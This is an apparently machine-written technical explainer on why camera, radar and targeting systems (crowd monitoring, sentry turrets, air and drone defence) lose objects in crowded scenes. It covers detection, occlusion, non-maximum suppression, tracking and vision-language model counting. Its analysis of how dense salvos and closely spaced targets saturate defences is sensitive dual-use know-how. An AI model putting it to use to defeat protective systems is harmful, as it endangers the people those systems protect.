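# Why AI security and targeting systems fail when many objects appear at once

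## What these systems do and why the number of objects matters

Automated security and targeting systems use sensors and software to find, follow and identify objects so that a person or a machine can respond. They include railway cameras that alert staff when a platform becomes too full, gun turrets that monitor a border, and radars that direct missiles at incoming aircraft.

Operators want these systems to handle volume and to act quickly. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the official assessment of a French trial of crowd-watching software. The British Rapier air-defence system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017),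 a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Volume and speed matter most when a lot is happening at once, which is also when the software has the most chances to go wrong.

### From sensor to response

These systems work in stages. A sensor, such as a camera, radar or microphone, produces an image or a scan. Software called a detector searches it and reports that an object of some kind is at some place; each report is called a detection. A tracker joins detections from successive images into a track, a running record of one object's position, motion and identity. It must determine which new detection belongs to which existing track, a problem engineers call data association. An identification step sorts objects into kinds (person or suitcase, airliner or missile), and another step proposes or selects a response. A human supervisor may have to approve each response,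 or may only watch and intervene if necessary.

The order varies between systems. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a Center for a New American Security study of American drone defences, lists the steps as find, fix, identify, track, defeat and assess. In any order, later stages miss what earlier ones missed, so a tracker cannot follow an object that the detector never reported.

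In the French trial, cameras already in place in streets and stations feed software that is allowed to flag eight kinds of event. CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, a guide from the French data-protection authority, lists all eight, including an abandoned object, a person in a prohibited area, a crowd movement and too high a density of people. An authorised agent checks every alert and decides what to do, and the law rules out facial recognition. Parliament authorised the trial in 2023 for the Paris Olympics and other large events. A law of 18 August 2026 extended it to the end of 2030, as Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026) reports. The system can fail at its first step, the cameras. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF reviewed its footage and found that none of the cameras it had set up to measure density had been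 in a position to detect the problem.

The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean firm DODAAM, is an automated gun turret with daylight and thermal cameras. It can reportedly detect a human-sized target 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. Such sentries recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. DODAAM first designed the turret to operate entirely on its own, then added safeguards when prospective buyers worried about mistakes. The company said in 2017 that all its customers had chosen the mode that requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. Two other turrets in SIPRI's survey, the SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech, reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over.

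Air defence leaves less time for that. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that is a warship's last line of defence. Once its radar detects an object, the control computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. If several objects qualify, guns of this class generally engage the most imminent threat first. SIPRI had little information but assumed that these guns normally fire without waiting for approval, while a supervisor can abort.

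Small drones are hard for this kind of system to handle, because radars optimised for fast, high-flying jets often fail to pick up slow, low and small objects. Pettyjohn and Campbell favour combining sensors. A microphone or radio receiver detects something, and a camera or radar then confirms that it is a hostile drone and measures its position precisely enough for a weapon to engage it.

### Which parts learn and which follow rules

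People often call all of this "AI-controlled", although much of it involves no machine learning. In machine learning, engineers fit a program to a large set of examples instead of writing its rule themselves. Modern camera detectors work this way. The French software combines the two approaches. Its makers trained it on images, but a setting determines when a suitcase counts as abandoned, for instance when nobody has stood beside it for a minute. The software does not keep learning once in use.

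Trackers mostly follow fixed rules. *TrackFlood* (2026), a paper on the perception software of self-driving cars, describes the usual design. For each track, a formula called a Kalman filter predicts where the object will be in the next image if it keeps its current speed. The tracker scores every pairing of a predicted position with a new detection, then picks the set of pairings with the best total score. An unmatched detection starts a new track, and a track ends if it goes unmatched for some time. None of these steps needs machine learning, though some trackers add a learned measure of what each object looks like. A wrong pairing can move a track from one real object to another, an error called an identity switch.

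Traditional air defence uses even less machine learning. The Phalanx checks targets using arithmetic on their position and speed, and SIPRI judged that the operating principle of such systems had not changed since the American Mark 56 of the Second World War. Many missile-defence systems also send a radio query to approaching aircraft, but this can only confirm friends, and an aircraft that doesn't answer remains unknown. Automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s, but machine learning in weapons was still experimental in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises SIPRI's findings. Pettyjohn and Campbell reported in 2025 that some advanced counter-drone systems use AI-based computer vision to compare data from several sensors and identify targets quickly.

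Learned parts and fixed rules respond differently to a crowded scene. A learned detector loses accuracy on scenes unlike its training images, and the Comité d'évaluation named crowd size, weather and light among the conditions that training images often fail to cover. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same measurements however full the scene is, but a crowd can spoil those measurements. The Phalanx, for example, engages only objects within a preset range of speeds, and an object outside that range stays exempt until a person changes the setting.

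### Counting the errors

Suppose ten drones are in front of a sensor and the software reports nine drones. Eight of the reports are correct, and the ninth is for a bird. The two drones the software did not report are missed detections, and the report of the bird is a false alarm. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 8 of 9, or about 89%.

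A detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and engineers can trade recall against precision by choosing how high that score must be before the software reports the candidate. With a lower threshold, the detector might find nine of the ten drones but also report four birds. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 9 of 13, about 69%. A recall figure therefore means little without the precision at the same threshold.

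What counts as a false alarm depends on the job. The Comité d’évaluation separates technical errors, where the software is wrong, from alerts that are correct but useless, such as one for a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks. Both take up an operator's time.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because staff look at every alert anyway. To measure recall, somebody has to watch all the footage the software analysed and note what it missed, and the French operators rarely did. At one Paralympic venue, the software detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone. Nobody checked whether it had missed other patrols until the committee asked, and it had missed none. Recall is also unknown for a five-month police trial of face recognition in Western Australia. According to KultureGeek's *Reconnaissance faciale*, 9 of the trial's 292 alerts were wrong, so precision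 was about 97%, but nobody knows how many wanted people passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

### What "many" can mean

As the number of objects in front of one sensor rises from 5 to 50 to 200, the scene becomes more crowded in four different ways, which strain different stages of the system.

The total number is how many objects the system must handle, and density is how many share a given area of the scene. If all 200 objects stand in the view that held 5, density rises fortyfold. If the operator spreads them over forty cameras with 5 in each view, the control room still has 200 objects to handle, but each detector's task is no harder than before. Density is mainly a problem for detectors, because close objects hide one another (occlusion) and many detectors delete overlapping boxes as presumed duplicates (non-maximum suppression).

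Similarity is how hard the objects are to tell apart. A tracker following 200 people in varied clothing can use their appearance, but with 200 identical drones it must rely mostly on position and motion. Similarity can defeat identification even when there are few objects. For example, if an armed drone and an unarmed decoy have the same radar return, a system can't tell them apart by that return alone. Rate of arrival is how many objects appear in a given time. A system at a station gate has time to process each of 200 people if they pass over an hour, at just over three a minute, but may not if they all pass within one minute.

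Published figures are usually only totals. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary on drone warfare, counts 10,946 propeller-driven drones and 9,458 jet-powered ones sent into Ukrainian airspace during the autumn of 2026. If the count runs from 1 September to the article's appearance in mid-November, that is roughly 265 a day. The propeller-driven total includes unarmed decoys, so similarity between objects matters as well as their number. Whether a radar's software can handle them depends on how many drones the radar has in view at once, how close together they fly and how quickly they arrive, and a daily average for the whole country does not show any of these.

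### Three ways of failing

More objects can lead to more errors in three ways. The chance of error on each object may rise. That chance may stay the same while the total number of errors grows with the number of objects. Or the objects may exceed a fixed capacity, such as the number of tracks the software can hold. The table applies invented but plausible rates to the example of 5, 50 and 200 objects and gives the average number of objects the system loses.

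| Assumption | 5 objects | 50 objects | 200 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate climbs with density: 2%, 5%, 20% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Miss rate stays at 2% | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| No misses, but room for only 100 tracks | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The constant miss rate in the table is harmless for some jobs but not for others. A crowd camera that counts 196 people out of 200 will raise the same density alert as one that counts them all, but if a drone defence misses 4 drones out of 200, nobody fires at those four. If misses are independent, the chance of finding every object is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of objects, which is about 90% for 5 objects, 36% for 50 and under 2% for 200. Real misses are not fully independent, since glare across part of an image can hide several objects together, but a detector that finds 98% of objects will still very often miss part of a large group.

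LB.ua puts the average interception rate at about 80% for ordinary drones and between 60 and 70% for jet-powered ones. Even if the rate stays at 80%, an average of one drone gets through in an attack by 5, and 40 get through in an attack by 200. These averages cover every stage from radar to interceptor, and they do not show whether the rate fell on the nights with the heaviest attacks.

A system's capacity is separate from its accuracy. SIPRI cites reports that the Russian S-400 air-defence system can track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. If those figures are accurate, the system could track 200 aircraft, but that is more than five times the number it could engage at once. Engineers call it saturation when objects arrive faster than some stage of a system can handle them.

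A single trial with 200 objects cannot show which of these causes is responsible. If 40 go missing, the detector may have failed to distinguish them from their neighbours, or the tracker may have run out of room. Trials with different numbers of objects are more informative. The share of lost objects stays flat if the error rate is constant, grows with density if crowding raises the error rate, and starts to climb steadily once the limit is passed if capacity is fixed. The remedies also differ, because a better detector would only send more detections to a tracker that is already full.

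### Drone swarms in late 2026

Many drones can attack at once without coordinating. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian defence outlet, reserves "swarm" for autonomous drones that perform a common mission with limited human control, exchange information and reassign tasks after losses. A hundred drones launched together along preset routes are a salvo. Russia sends hundreds of drones in one attack, but these do not meet the definition of a swarm because there is no public evidence that they reorganise in flight. Ukraine has coordinated drones, but only in groups of three, eight or at most twenty-five. In Militarnyi's judgement, neither side has coordinated drones at scale. A sensor could therefore already realistically face 200 objects at once, but they are far more likely to be a salvo than a swarm.

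The strongest public evidence concerns small groups. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. In Ukraine, front-line troops use group control to deliver cargo, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The software plans routes that avoid collisions, and one operator switches between the drones, flying each by hand only in the final minutes. This falls well short of a swarm as Militarnyi defines it. The ministry, reporting on its own programme, also says the system doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month.

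The Ukrainian firm Swarmer had its first reported combat success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and says it has since tested groups of up to 25, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, but the total does not show how many involved several drones acting together. In China, state television broadcast a demonstration of the Atlas swarm system in March 2026, and the state electronics group CETC says the country is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. CETC also cautions that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat, according to Liang (2026) in *Drone swarm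 tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that drones use to share data are hard to enlarge.

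## How detectors lose objects that stand close together

A detector can tell two objects apart only if its sensor recorded them as two. Even then, the detector may delete one of the two reports when it removes duplicates.

### Resolution and occlusion

Resolution is the smallest separation at which two objects produce two distinct signals. A pulsed radar can separate two objects at different distances if the difference exceeds c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. With a bandwidth of 10 MHz, that is 15 metres. To separate objects at the same distance, the radar needs a beam narrower than the gap between them, and the beam widens as it travels. A one-degree beam is about 87 metres wide at 5 km but about 9 metres wide at 500 metres. Eight drones flying side by side at intervals of 10 metres span 70 metres. At 5 km, this radar could register all eight as one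 return, and it would separate them only when they were much closer to it.

In a crowd, people partly block the camera's view of one another, which is called occlusion. A higher-resolution camera adds detail to the visible parts of a person but cannot show the hidden parts, which would take a second viewpoint.

Density increases occlusion, but the camera's position can matter more. In *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a set of annotated indoor images, 30.3% of people overlapped someone else. The rate was highest (38.3%) in the scene with the fewest people, a corridor where people passed close to a ground-level camera.

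*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) measured how occlusion affects detection on KITTI, a public set of images taken from a car on German roads. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), which may explain a little of the gap. Training the detector on images with parts of people masked out raised its accuracy on KITTI's hard cases by about 4 points, but brought no gain on a second dataset.

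A system can sometimes detect that a pedestrian is occluded. Onyenweaku and colleagues do this by comparing two estimates of the pedestrian's distance. One comes from the height of the pedestrian's box, which hardly changes when a parked car hides the legs, because the detector has learned to draw boxes around whole bodies. The other comes from a depth model, which estimates how far away each pixel is. It gives the distance of the nearest surface in the box, which in this case is the car. In one image, the height and depth estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a visible pedestrian but 20.8 and 13.6 metres for an occluded one. The estimates disagreed more for a heavily occluded pedestrian than for a visible one in about 91% of comparisons. Later stages of the system could give less weight to detections where the estimates disagree. The method needs a box, so it cannot help with pedestrians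 the detector has missed altogether.

Occlusion also distorts the counts operators see. He, Yu and Wong (2026), in *GateTrace*, studied software that counted people walking through the tunnels of a football stadium. It recorded 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. To find where such losses arise, they used MOT20, a public set of crowd videos with hand-checked boxes around each person. Their counting system recovered 99 of 180 crossings by people who were less than a quarter visible. When they replaced the detector's boxes with the annotated ones and left the tracker and counting rules unchanged, it recovered 173, which removed 74 of the 81 losses. A real detector could not be expected to do as well, because the annotated boxes cover the whole body even when most of it is hidden.

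### How non-maximum suppression deletes real objects

Most camera detectors initially report each object many times. In training, many neighbouring positions in the image learn to predict the same person, and nothing penalises the repeats, as Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries*. The trained detector then surrounds each person with nearly identical boxes, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) has to reduce them to one. Zhao, Wan and Chan (2025), in *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes*, describe the usual procedure, which starts from a list of boxes with confidence scores:

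1. Accept the box with the highest score as a detection and take it off the list.
2. Delete every box on the list that overlaps the accepted box by more than a fixed threshold.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop when the list is empty.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

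Suppose two people stand side by side, each in a correct box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with the second box shifted 10 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure deletes the box with the lower score. If the shift is 20 pixels, the boxes share 2,000 pixels out of 6,000, so their IoU is 0.33 and the procedure keeps both. For a shift of d pixels the IoU is (40 − d)/(40 + d), which drops to 0.5 at about 13 pixels, or a third of a person's width.

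In a longer row, the loss depends on the scores as well as the spacing. If five people stand at intervals of 10 pixels, each box has an IoU of 0.6 with its immediate neighbours and at most 0.33 with the others. If the first, third and fifth boxes have the highest scores, the detector keeps those three, but if the second and fourth do, it keeps only those two. In a row of 200 people at this spacing, it would keep between 67 and 100 boxes, even though it had found everyone. At intervals of 20 pixels, it would keep all 200. Scores also fluctuate from one video frame to the next, so the detector can keep different boxes even when nobody moves.

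Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep the boxes for both people in the first example, but it would also let duplicates through. If the detector draws a second box around the first person and misplaces it by 8 pixels, the IoU of the two boxes is 32/48, or 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 removes the duplicate, but with a threshold of 0.7 the detector reports a person who is not there. A duplicate misplaced by 10 pixels has the same IoU as the real neighbour, so no threshold can remove the duplicate and keep the neighbour.

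The procedure also assumes that the box with the highest score is the best placed, which is less often true under occlusion. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian whose head alone is visible. The detector may give the box a high score for containing a person even though the edges of the body are uncertain. If the box is badly placed, it can cause the procedure to delete a neighbour's correct box. The paper's detector lowers the score of a box whose edges are uncertain. Together with two other changes, this raised recall from 67.8% to 71.3% on CrowdHuman, a public set of crowd photographs. Precision also rose, from 83.8% to 85.8%, so the gain did not come from simply reporting more boxes.

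### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Soft-NMS, a method from 2017, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. A common version multiplies the score by e^(−IoU²/0.5). For the neighbour with an IoU of 0.6, the factor is 0.49, so a score of 0.8 falls to 0.39. For a close duplicate with an IoU of 0.9, the factor is 0.20, so the same score falls to 0.16. A system that reports every box above 0.3 would keep the neighbour and drop the duplicate, but it would also keep a badly placed duplicate that overlaps less.

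Other designs vary the threshold with density. Zhao and colleagues train the detector to predict a density map, which estimates how many people share each part of the image. The method depends on the accuracy of this map, which sets the threshold. The threshold rises from 0.5 in the emptiest part of the image to 0.8 in the fullest, so two boxes with an IoU of 0.6 could count as two people in a crowd and as one person on an otherwise empty pavement.

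Suppression can also compare only the visible parts of bodies, which overlap less than whole bodies do. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* that this takes a lot of manual work, because annotators have to mark the visible parts in the training images.

A detector normally produces one box from each proposal, which is a candidate region of the image. CrowdDet, a detector from 2020, can produce several boxes from one proposal, and these boxes cannot suppress each other, as Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner (2025) explain in *CrowdQuery*. CrowdDet can therefore keep a box for each of two people who stand almost in the same place.

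Set-prediction detectors, starting with DETR in 2020, do not use the suppression step. They have a fixed number of prediction slots, called queries, and each slot predicts either one object or nothing. During training, an algorithm pairs each real person with exactly one slot and penalises any other slot that predicts the same person, so the detector learns not to produce duplicates.

In a crowd, a detector has trouble learning which slot should report a person, because many slots cover nearly the same place. Huang and colleagues consider two slots so similar that both always give the same confidence p. One is paired with a real person and should give 1, while the other should give 0. Their combined training loss is −[log p + log(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.5, so training settles on two boxes with confidence 0.5 instead of one confident box. The system then reports the person twice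 if the reporting threshold is below 0.5, and not at all if it is above. To fix this, Huang and colleagues add a code to each slot, computed from how it differs from nearby slots with higher scores, so that training can give the two slots different confidences.

A fixed number of slots also limits how many objects a detector can report. A detector with 100 slots will miss at least half the objects in a scene of 200, however clear the image is.

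### Results on CrowdHuman

Images in CrowdHuman contain 22.64 people on average. Researchers mostly report two figures for detectors tested on it, average precision (AP) and the log-average miss rate. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls. It would be 100% if the detector found everyone and gave every correct box a higher score than any false one. A box normally counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. The log-average miss rate summarizes the share of people missed when false alarms are rare. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels, from one per hundred images to one per image, and a lower figure is better.

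| How the detector handles overlap | AP (%) | Log-average miss rate (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 85.8 | 42.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Soft-NMS | 88.2 | 42.9 | Huang and colleagues |
| Density-dependent threshold, with density-guided training | 90.4 | 41.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Several predictions per proposal | 90.7 | 41.4 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Set prediction, 500 slots | 92.6 | 43.1 | Huang and colleagues |
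| Set prediction with more distinct slots, 500 slots | 93.6 | 39.2 | Huang and colleagues |
| Set prediction with a density map | 94.0 | 39.0 | Dähling and colleagues |

From the top of the table to the bottom, AP rises by 8.2 points but the miss rate falls by only 3.9. This is probably because AP counts people whom the detector finds at low confidence, when false alarms are already common, and the miss rate does not. The miss rate matters more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, and the best detector in the table still misses 39% of people by this measure. Dähling and colleagues note that results on CrowdHuman have converged over recent publications. Their best detector also reintroduces suppression in another form, because the set-prediction design it builds on removes overlapping slots between processing stages.

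Better suppression alone has done little to lower the miss rate. When Zhao and colleagues used density to decide which positions should learn to predict which person, the miss rate of one detector (FCOS) fell from 54.0% to 44.5%. Adding a density-dependent suppression threshold lowered it only to 44.1%. On two other detectors, the threshold raised the miss rate by 0.2 points, although AP improved on all three. An earlier density-dependent method, Adaptive NMS, had a miss rate of 47.7%, compared with 46.3% for the plain detector it was built on.

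The amount of overlap in the images supports the same conclusion. CrowdHuman has 2.40 overlaps per image. If these are pairs of people with an IoU above 0.5, suppression at that threshold could delete at most 2.4 of the 22.64 people in an average image, or about 11%, provided the detector drew every box correctly. Small real-time detectors miss far more. Most of those that Wang and colleagues compared found between 66% and 72% of the people, and YOLO26n, a recent model in the widely used YOLO series, found 67.1%. Many of the missing people must therefore have had a low score or a badly placed box before suppression began.

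The effect of the slot limit is visible well before a scene contains more people than slots. Huang and colleagues tested Deformable DETR, a common set-prediction detector, with different numbers of slots:

| Slots | AP (%) | Log-average miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.6 | 47.6 |
| 200 | 91.4 | 44.4 |
| 500 | 92.6 | 43.1 |
| 2,000 | 92.8 | 43.3 |

Accuracy is clearly lower with 100 slots than with 500, even though 100 is more than four for each person in an average image. Slots specialise in particular regions and shapes during training, so a dense group can probably use up the slots suited to its part of the image while others remain unused. Adding slots beyond 500 barely improves accuracy.

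Dähling and colleagues compared detectors on STCrowd, a dataset of pedestrians in crowded scenes. A version of their own detector that estimates positions in three dimensions found 74.4% of fully visible people, 65.7% of those up to half hidden and 57.6% of those more than half hidden. Recall also fell as occlusion increased for every other detector they compared. These figures are not comparable with the KITTI miss rates, because the detector had to locate each person's centre to within a metre or less using a single camera. Some of the people counted as missed were detected but put in the wrong place.

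### Tiny targets

Drones in the air usually have more space around them than people in a crowd, but a distant drone covers very few pixels. If a camera has 3,840 pixels across a 30-degree view, each pixel spans about 14 cm at a distance of 1 km, so a drone half a metre wide is about 4 pixels wide. Many small detectors first shrink the image. Wang and colleagues, for example, use an input of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking this camera's image to a width of 640 pixels would leave the drone less than one pixel wide.

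Detectors also lose detail while processing an image. For a 640-pixel input, the finest grid in Wang and colleagues' network has 80 by 80 cells, so each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels. Two 4-pixel drones can fall into the same cell. If the detector predicts only one box per cell, it may report only one of them, even though the camera recorded both and their boxes do not overlap.

At this size, a small error in a box's position lowers its IoU sharply. If a detector misplaces a box of 40 by 100 pixels by one pixel sideways, its IoU with the correct box is still 0.95. For a box of 4 by 4 pixels, the same error reduces the IoU to 0.6, and an error of one pixel both sideways and downwards reduces it to 0.39. A test that requires an IoU of 0.5 would then count the drone as missed and the box as a false alarm. Suppression can also fail, because two boxes for one drone can overlap so little that both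 survive and the detector reports the drone twice.

Pedestrian data suggest that people's small size in the image can matter more than crowding. CityPersons, a set of street scenes, averages only 6.47 people per image, against nearly 23 in CrowdHuman. Yet Wang and colleagues' baseline detector had a lower recall on CityPersons (51.3%) than on CrowdHuman (67.8%). CityPersons images are 2,048 pixels wide, so a 640-pixel input shrinks them to less than a third of their width. Zhao and colleagues enlarged the same images by 30% and reached an AP of more than 96%. Image size accounts for only part of the difference, because they also used larger detectors and a standard subset that leaves out the smallest and most heavily occluded people.

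Engineers can avoid shrinking an image by cutting it into tiles and running the detector on each at full resolution. An image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels needs 24 tiles of 640 by 640, which takes roughly 24 times as much computing as running the detector once on the shrunken image. Tiling does not help if the drones have already merged in the camera's original image.

### How general vision-language models cope with full scenes

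Vision-language models, such as recent versions of Gemini and Claude, answer questions about images in words. They can describe a scene without special training for it, but most become unreliable at counting as the number of objects grows. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on counting objects in photographs. The models gave the exact number in 59 to 92% of images with 2 to 10 objects, but in only 11 to 52% of images with 8 to 80 objects.

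The models' results varied widely on simpler images of black dots. Grok 4.20 gave the exact count at least 80% of the time only up to 3 dots, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so up to about 150. The test is strict, since an answer of 59 for 60 dots counts as wrong. The researchers also used a low reasoning setting where they could, so the figures may understate what some of the models can do.

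To see where the errors came from, Jia and colleagues let the models place a numbered tag on each object. In dense scenes, the models typically missed objects. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which pointed most precisely, left 14.5 of every 100 objects untagged and tagged 1.3 twice. It also placed 12.6 tags where there was no object. Missed objects and extra tags offset each other, so a total can look about right despite both errors. Tagging rarely made the final count more accurate.

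A model can separate the objects in an image and still count them wrongly. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on images of a Go board. The training images showed at most 49 stones, although the model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text. It was always right up to 49 stones and never right from 50. But a simple classifier recovered the correct number up to 120 from the output of the model's visual part. The stones were still distinct inside the model, which had not learned to connect so many of them with a number word. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in Qwen3-VL, a large public model, with some added noise in its vision. Because the stones never overlapped, the experiment does not show that such models can separate people in a real crowd.

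Describing a full scene also requires the model to match each attribute to the right object, which researchers call binding. A model shown a man with a red bag and a woman with a blue one may report that the woman has the red bag. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) calls such errors illusory conjunctions, a term from research on human vision, and notes that counting requires more correct bindings as the number of objects grows. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which a vision-language model described objects less accurately as more of them shared features.

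*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces these mix-ups in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to how it represents objects. The model builds each object's representation from reusable parts such as colour and shape, so the representation of a green T partly overlaps with those of a green L and a red T, and these representations interfere with one another. A security system searching for a person in a green jacket with a black bag would be most prone to this error in a crowd with many green jackets and many black bags.

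## How trackers confuse one object with another

Even if a detector finds every person in two successive images, its boxes do not show who in the first image is who in the second. The tracker matches people between images by position and motion, and sometimes by appearance. A wrong match transfers everything the system has recorded about one person to another. For instance, if an operator has marked a track as a suspect, the mark then follows a bystander, and the screen looks normal because everyone still has a box.

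### One tracking cycle

Most trackers repeat the same cycle for every new image. It begins with the Kalman filter's prediction of where each object will be if it keeps its current speed. The filter also estimates how far off each prediction may be. Once the tracker has matched a track to a detection, the filter combines the two:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K is a weight between 0 and 1. For a single coordinate, it equals P/(P + R), where P is the expected squared error of the prediction and R is that of the detection. If the prediction is typically off by 2 pixels and the detection by 1, K is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate lies four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the detection. If the detector misses the object, the filter cannot correct the prediction, and P grows from one image to the next.

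The tracker then rules out impossible pairings, which engineers call gating. At 25 images per second, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 6 cm between images, so a detection 3 metres away must be someone else. After two seconds without a detection, the same person could be 3 metres away, and the tracker has to consider everyone within that distance. Such gaps are common in crowds. *CrowdTrack* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of crowd videos, notes that when objects are frequently hidden, the filter can go without observations until its estimate drifts away from the real object.

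Each remaining pairing gets a mismatch score based on distance, box overlap, difference in appearance or a mixture of these. Because one detection may be the nearest to two tracks, most trackers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairings with the lowest total score. Finally, the tracker starts new tracks and ends those that have gone unmatched for longer than a time limit. If the limit is short, a person who walks behind a pillar comes out with a new identity, but if it is long, the tracker can attach an old track to a newcomer.

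*EECTracker* (Chu, Song and colleagues, 2026) follows drone swarms by matching detections to existing tracks in two rounds. The first round matches high-confidence detections by appearance and motion, and any left unmatched start new tracks. The second round uses low-confidence detections, which can only continue tracks that are still unmatched. ByteTrack, a popular tracker from 2022, also uses low-confidence detections, which helps in crowds because a half-hidden person often gets a low score.

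### A cheap assignment that is wrong

Suppose three people in identical coats are walking along a pavement opposite a camera, all at 1 metre per second. A is at 0 metres and B is at 1 metre, both walking right, while C is at 6 metres, walking left towards them. A tram then blocks the camera's view for four seconds. If all three keep the same speed and direction, A will be at 4 metres, B at 5 and C at 2 when the view clears.

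Behind the tram, C passes the other two. A speeds up to 1.3 metres per second and overtakes B, who slows to 0.8. When the tram has gone, the detector correctly reports people at 2.1 metres (C), 4.2 metres (B) and 5.2 metres (A). The tracker has six ways to pair the three tracks with the three detections. With squared distance as the cost, they come out as follows:

| Track A goes to | Track B goes to | Track C goes to | Total cost |
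|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m | 5.2 m | 2.1 m | 0.09 |
| 5.2 m | 4.2 m | 2.1 m | 2.09 (true) |
| 2.1 m | 5.2 m | 4.2 m | 8.49 |
| 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 5.2 m | 14.49 |
| 5.2 m | 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 14.69 |
| 4.2 m | 2.1 m | 5.2 m | 18.69 |

The best-scoring assignment swaps A and B, so the tracker makes two identity switches with no missed detections or false alarms. The error comes from assuming that people keep moving at the same speed. A better search would not fix it, because the algorithm already found the best-scoring assignment. A tracker that matched people only to their last known positions would swap A with C instead.

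The tracker doesn't correct the swap in the following images, because once A and B walk on at a steady pace, each track fits the person it now follows.

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A tracker can match n tracks one-to-one with n detections in n! ways, which is 6 for three objects, 3,628,800 for ten and about 3 × 10^64 for fifty. If it can also leave tracks and detections unmatched, to allow for missed detections and false alarms, there are 34 ways for three objects and more than 234 million for ten. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best-scoring combination without trying them all, but its running time still grows with the number of objects.

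A tracker's accuracy depends less on how many ways it could match detections to tracks than on how many of those matchings score nearly as well as the best one. Gating usually splits a scene into small groups that cannot be confused with one another. If ten people walk in five well-separated pairs, the tracker makes five separate choices between two options, so there are only 2^5 = 32 possible matchings. Two hundred people in a hundred such pairs require a hundred of these easy choices, while ten drones in one tight cluster can require a single choice among millions of matchings.

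More objects in the same space create more chances for confusion over time. Among 5 objects there are 10 pairs that could cross, among 50 there are 1,225, and among 200 there are 19,900. If each object passed close to every other object once, and each pass carried a 2% risk of an identity switch, an object in a group of 5 would have 4 passes and about a 92% chance of keeping its identity throughout. In a group of 50, it would have 49 passes and about a 37% chance. The actual number of close passes depends on how the objects move. People marching in a column, for example, keep the same neighbours and rarely cross paths.

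### What each family of methods gives up

In the tram example, suppose the prediction errors after four seconds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The probability of each assignment is then proportional to e^(−cost/2). The lowest-cost assignment has a probability of 72%, the true one 27%, and the other four share about 1%. The main families of tracking methods differ in how they treat the second most likely assignment, which is the true one here.

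Most camera trackers, including ByteTrack and its predecessor SORT, keep only the single best assignment of detections to tracks. They are fast and always have an answer available, but they cannot return to a discarded alternative when better evidence arrives.

To reduce the risk of a wrong match, joint probabilistic data association moves each track to an average of the detections, weighted by how probable each pairing is. After the tram, if the tracker gives the detections nearly full weight, track A moves to about 4.4 metres and track B to about 4.9. Neither position is where a person stands, and the tracks are now half a metre apart although the two people are a metre apart. If objects stay close together for many images, their tracks can merge, which engineers call coalescence, and the tracker then loses their separate identities.

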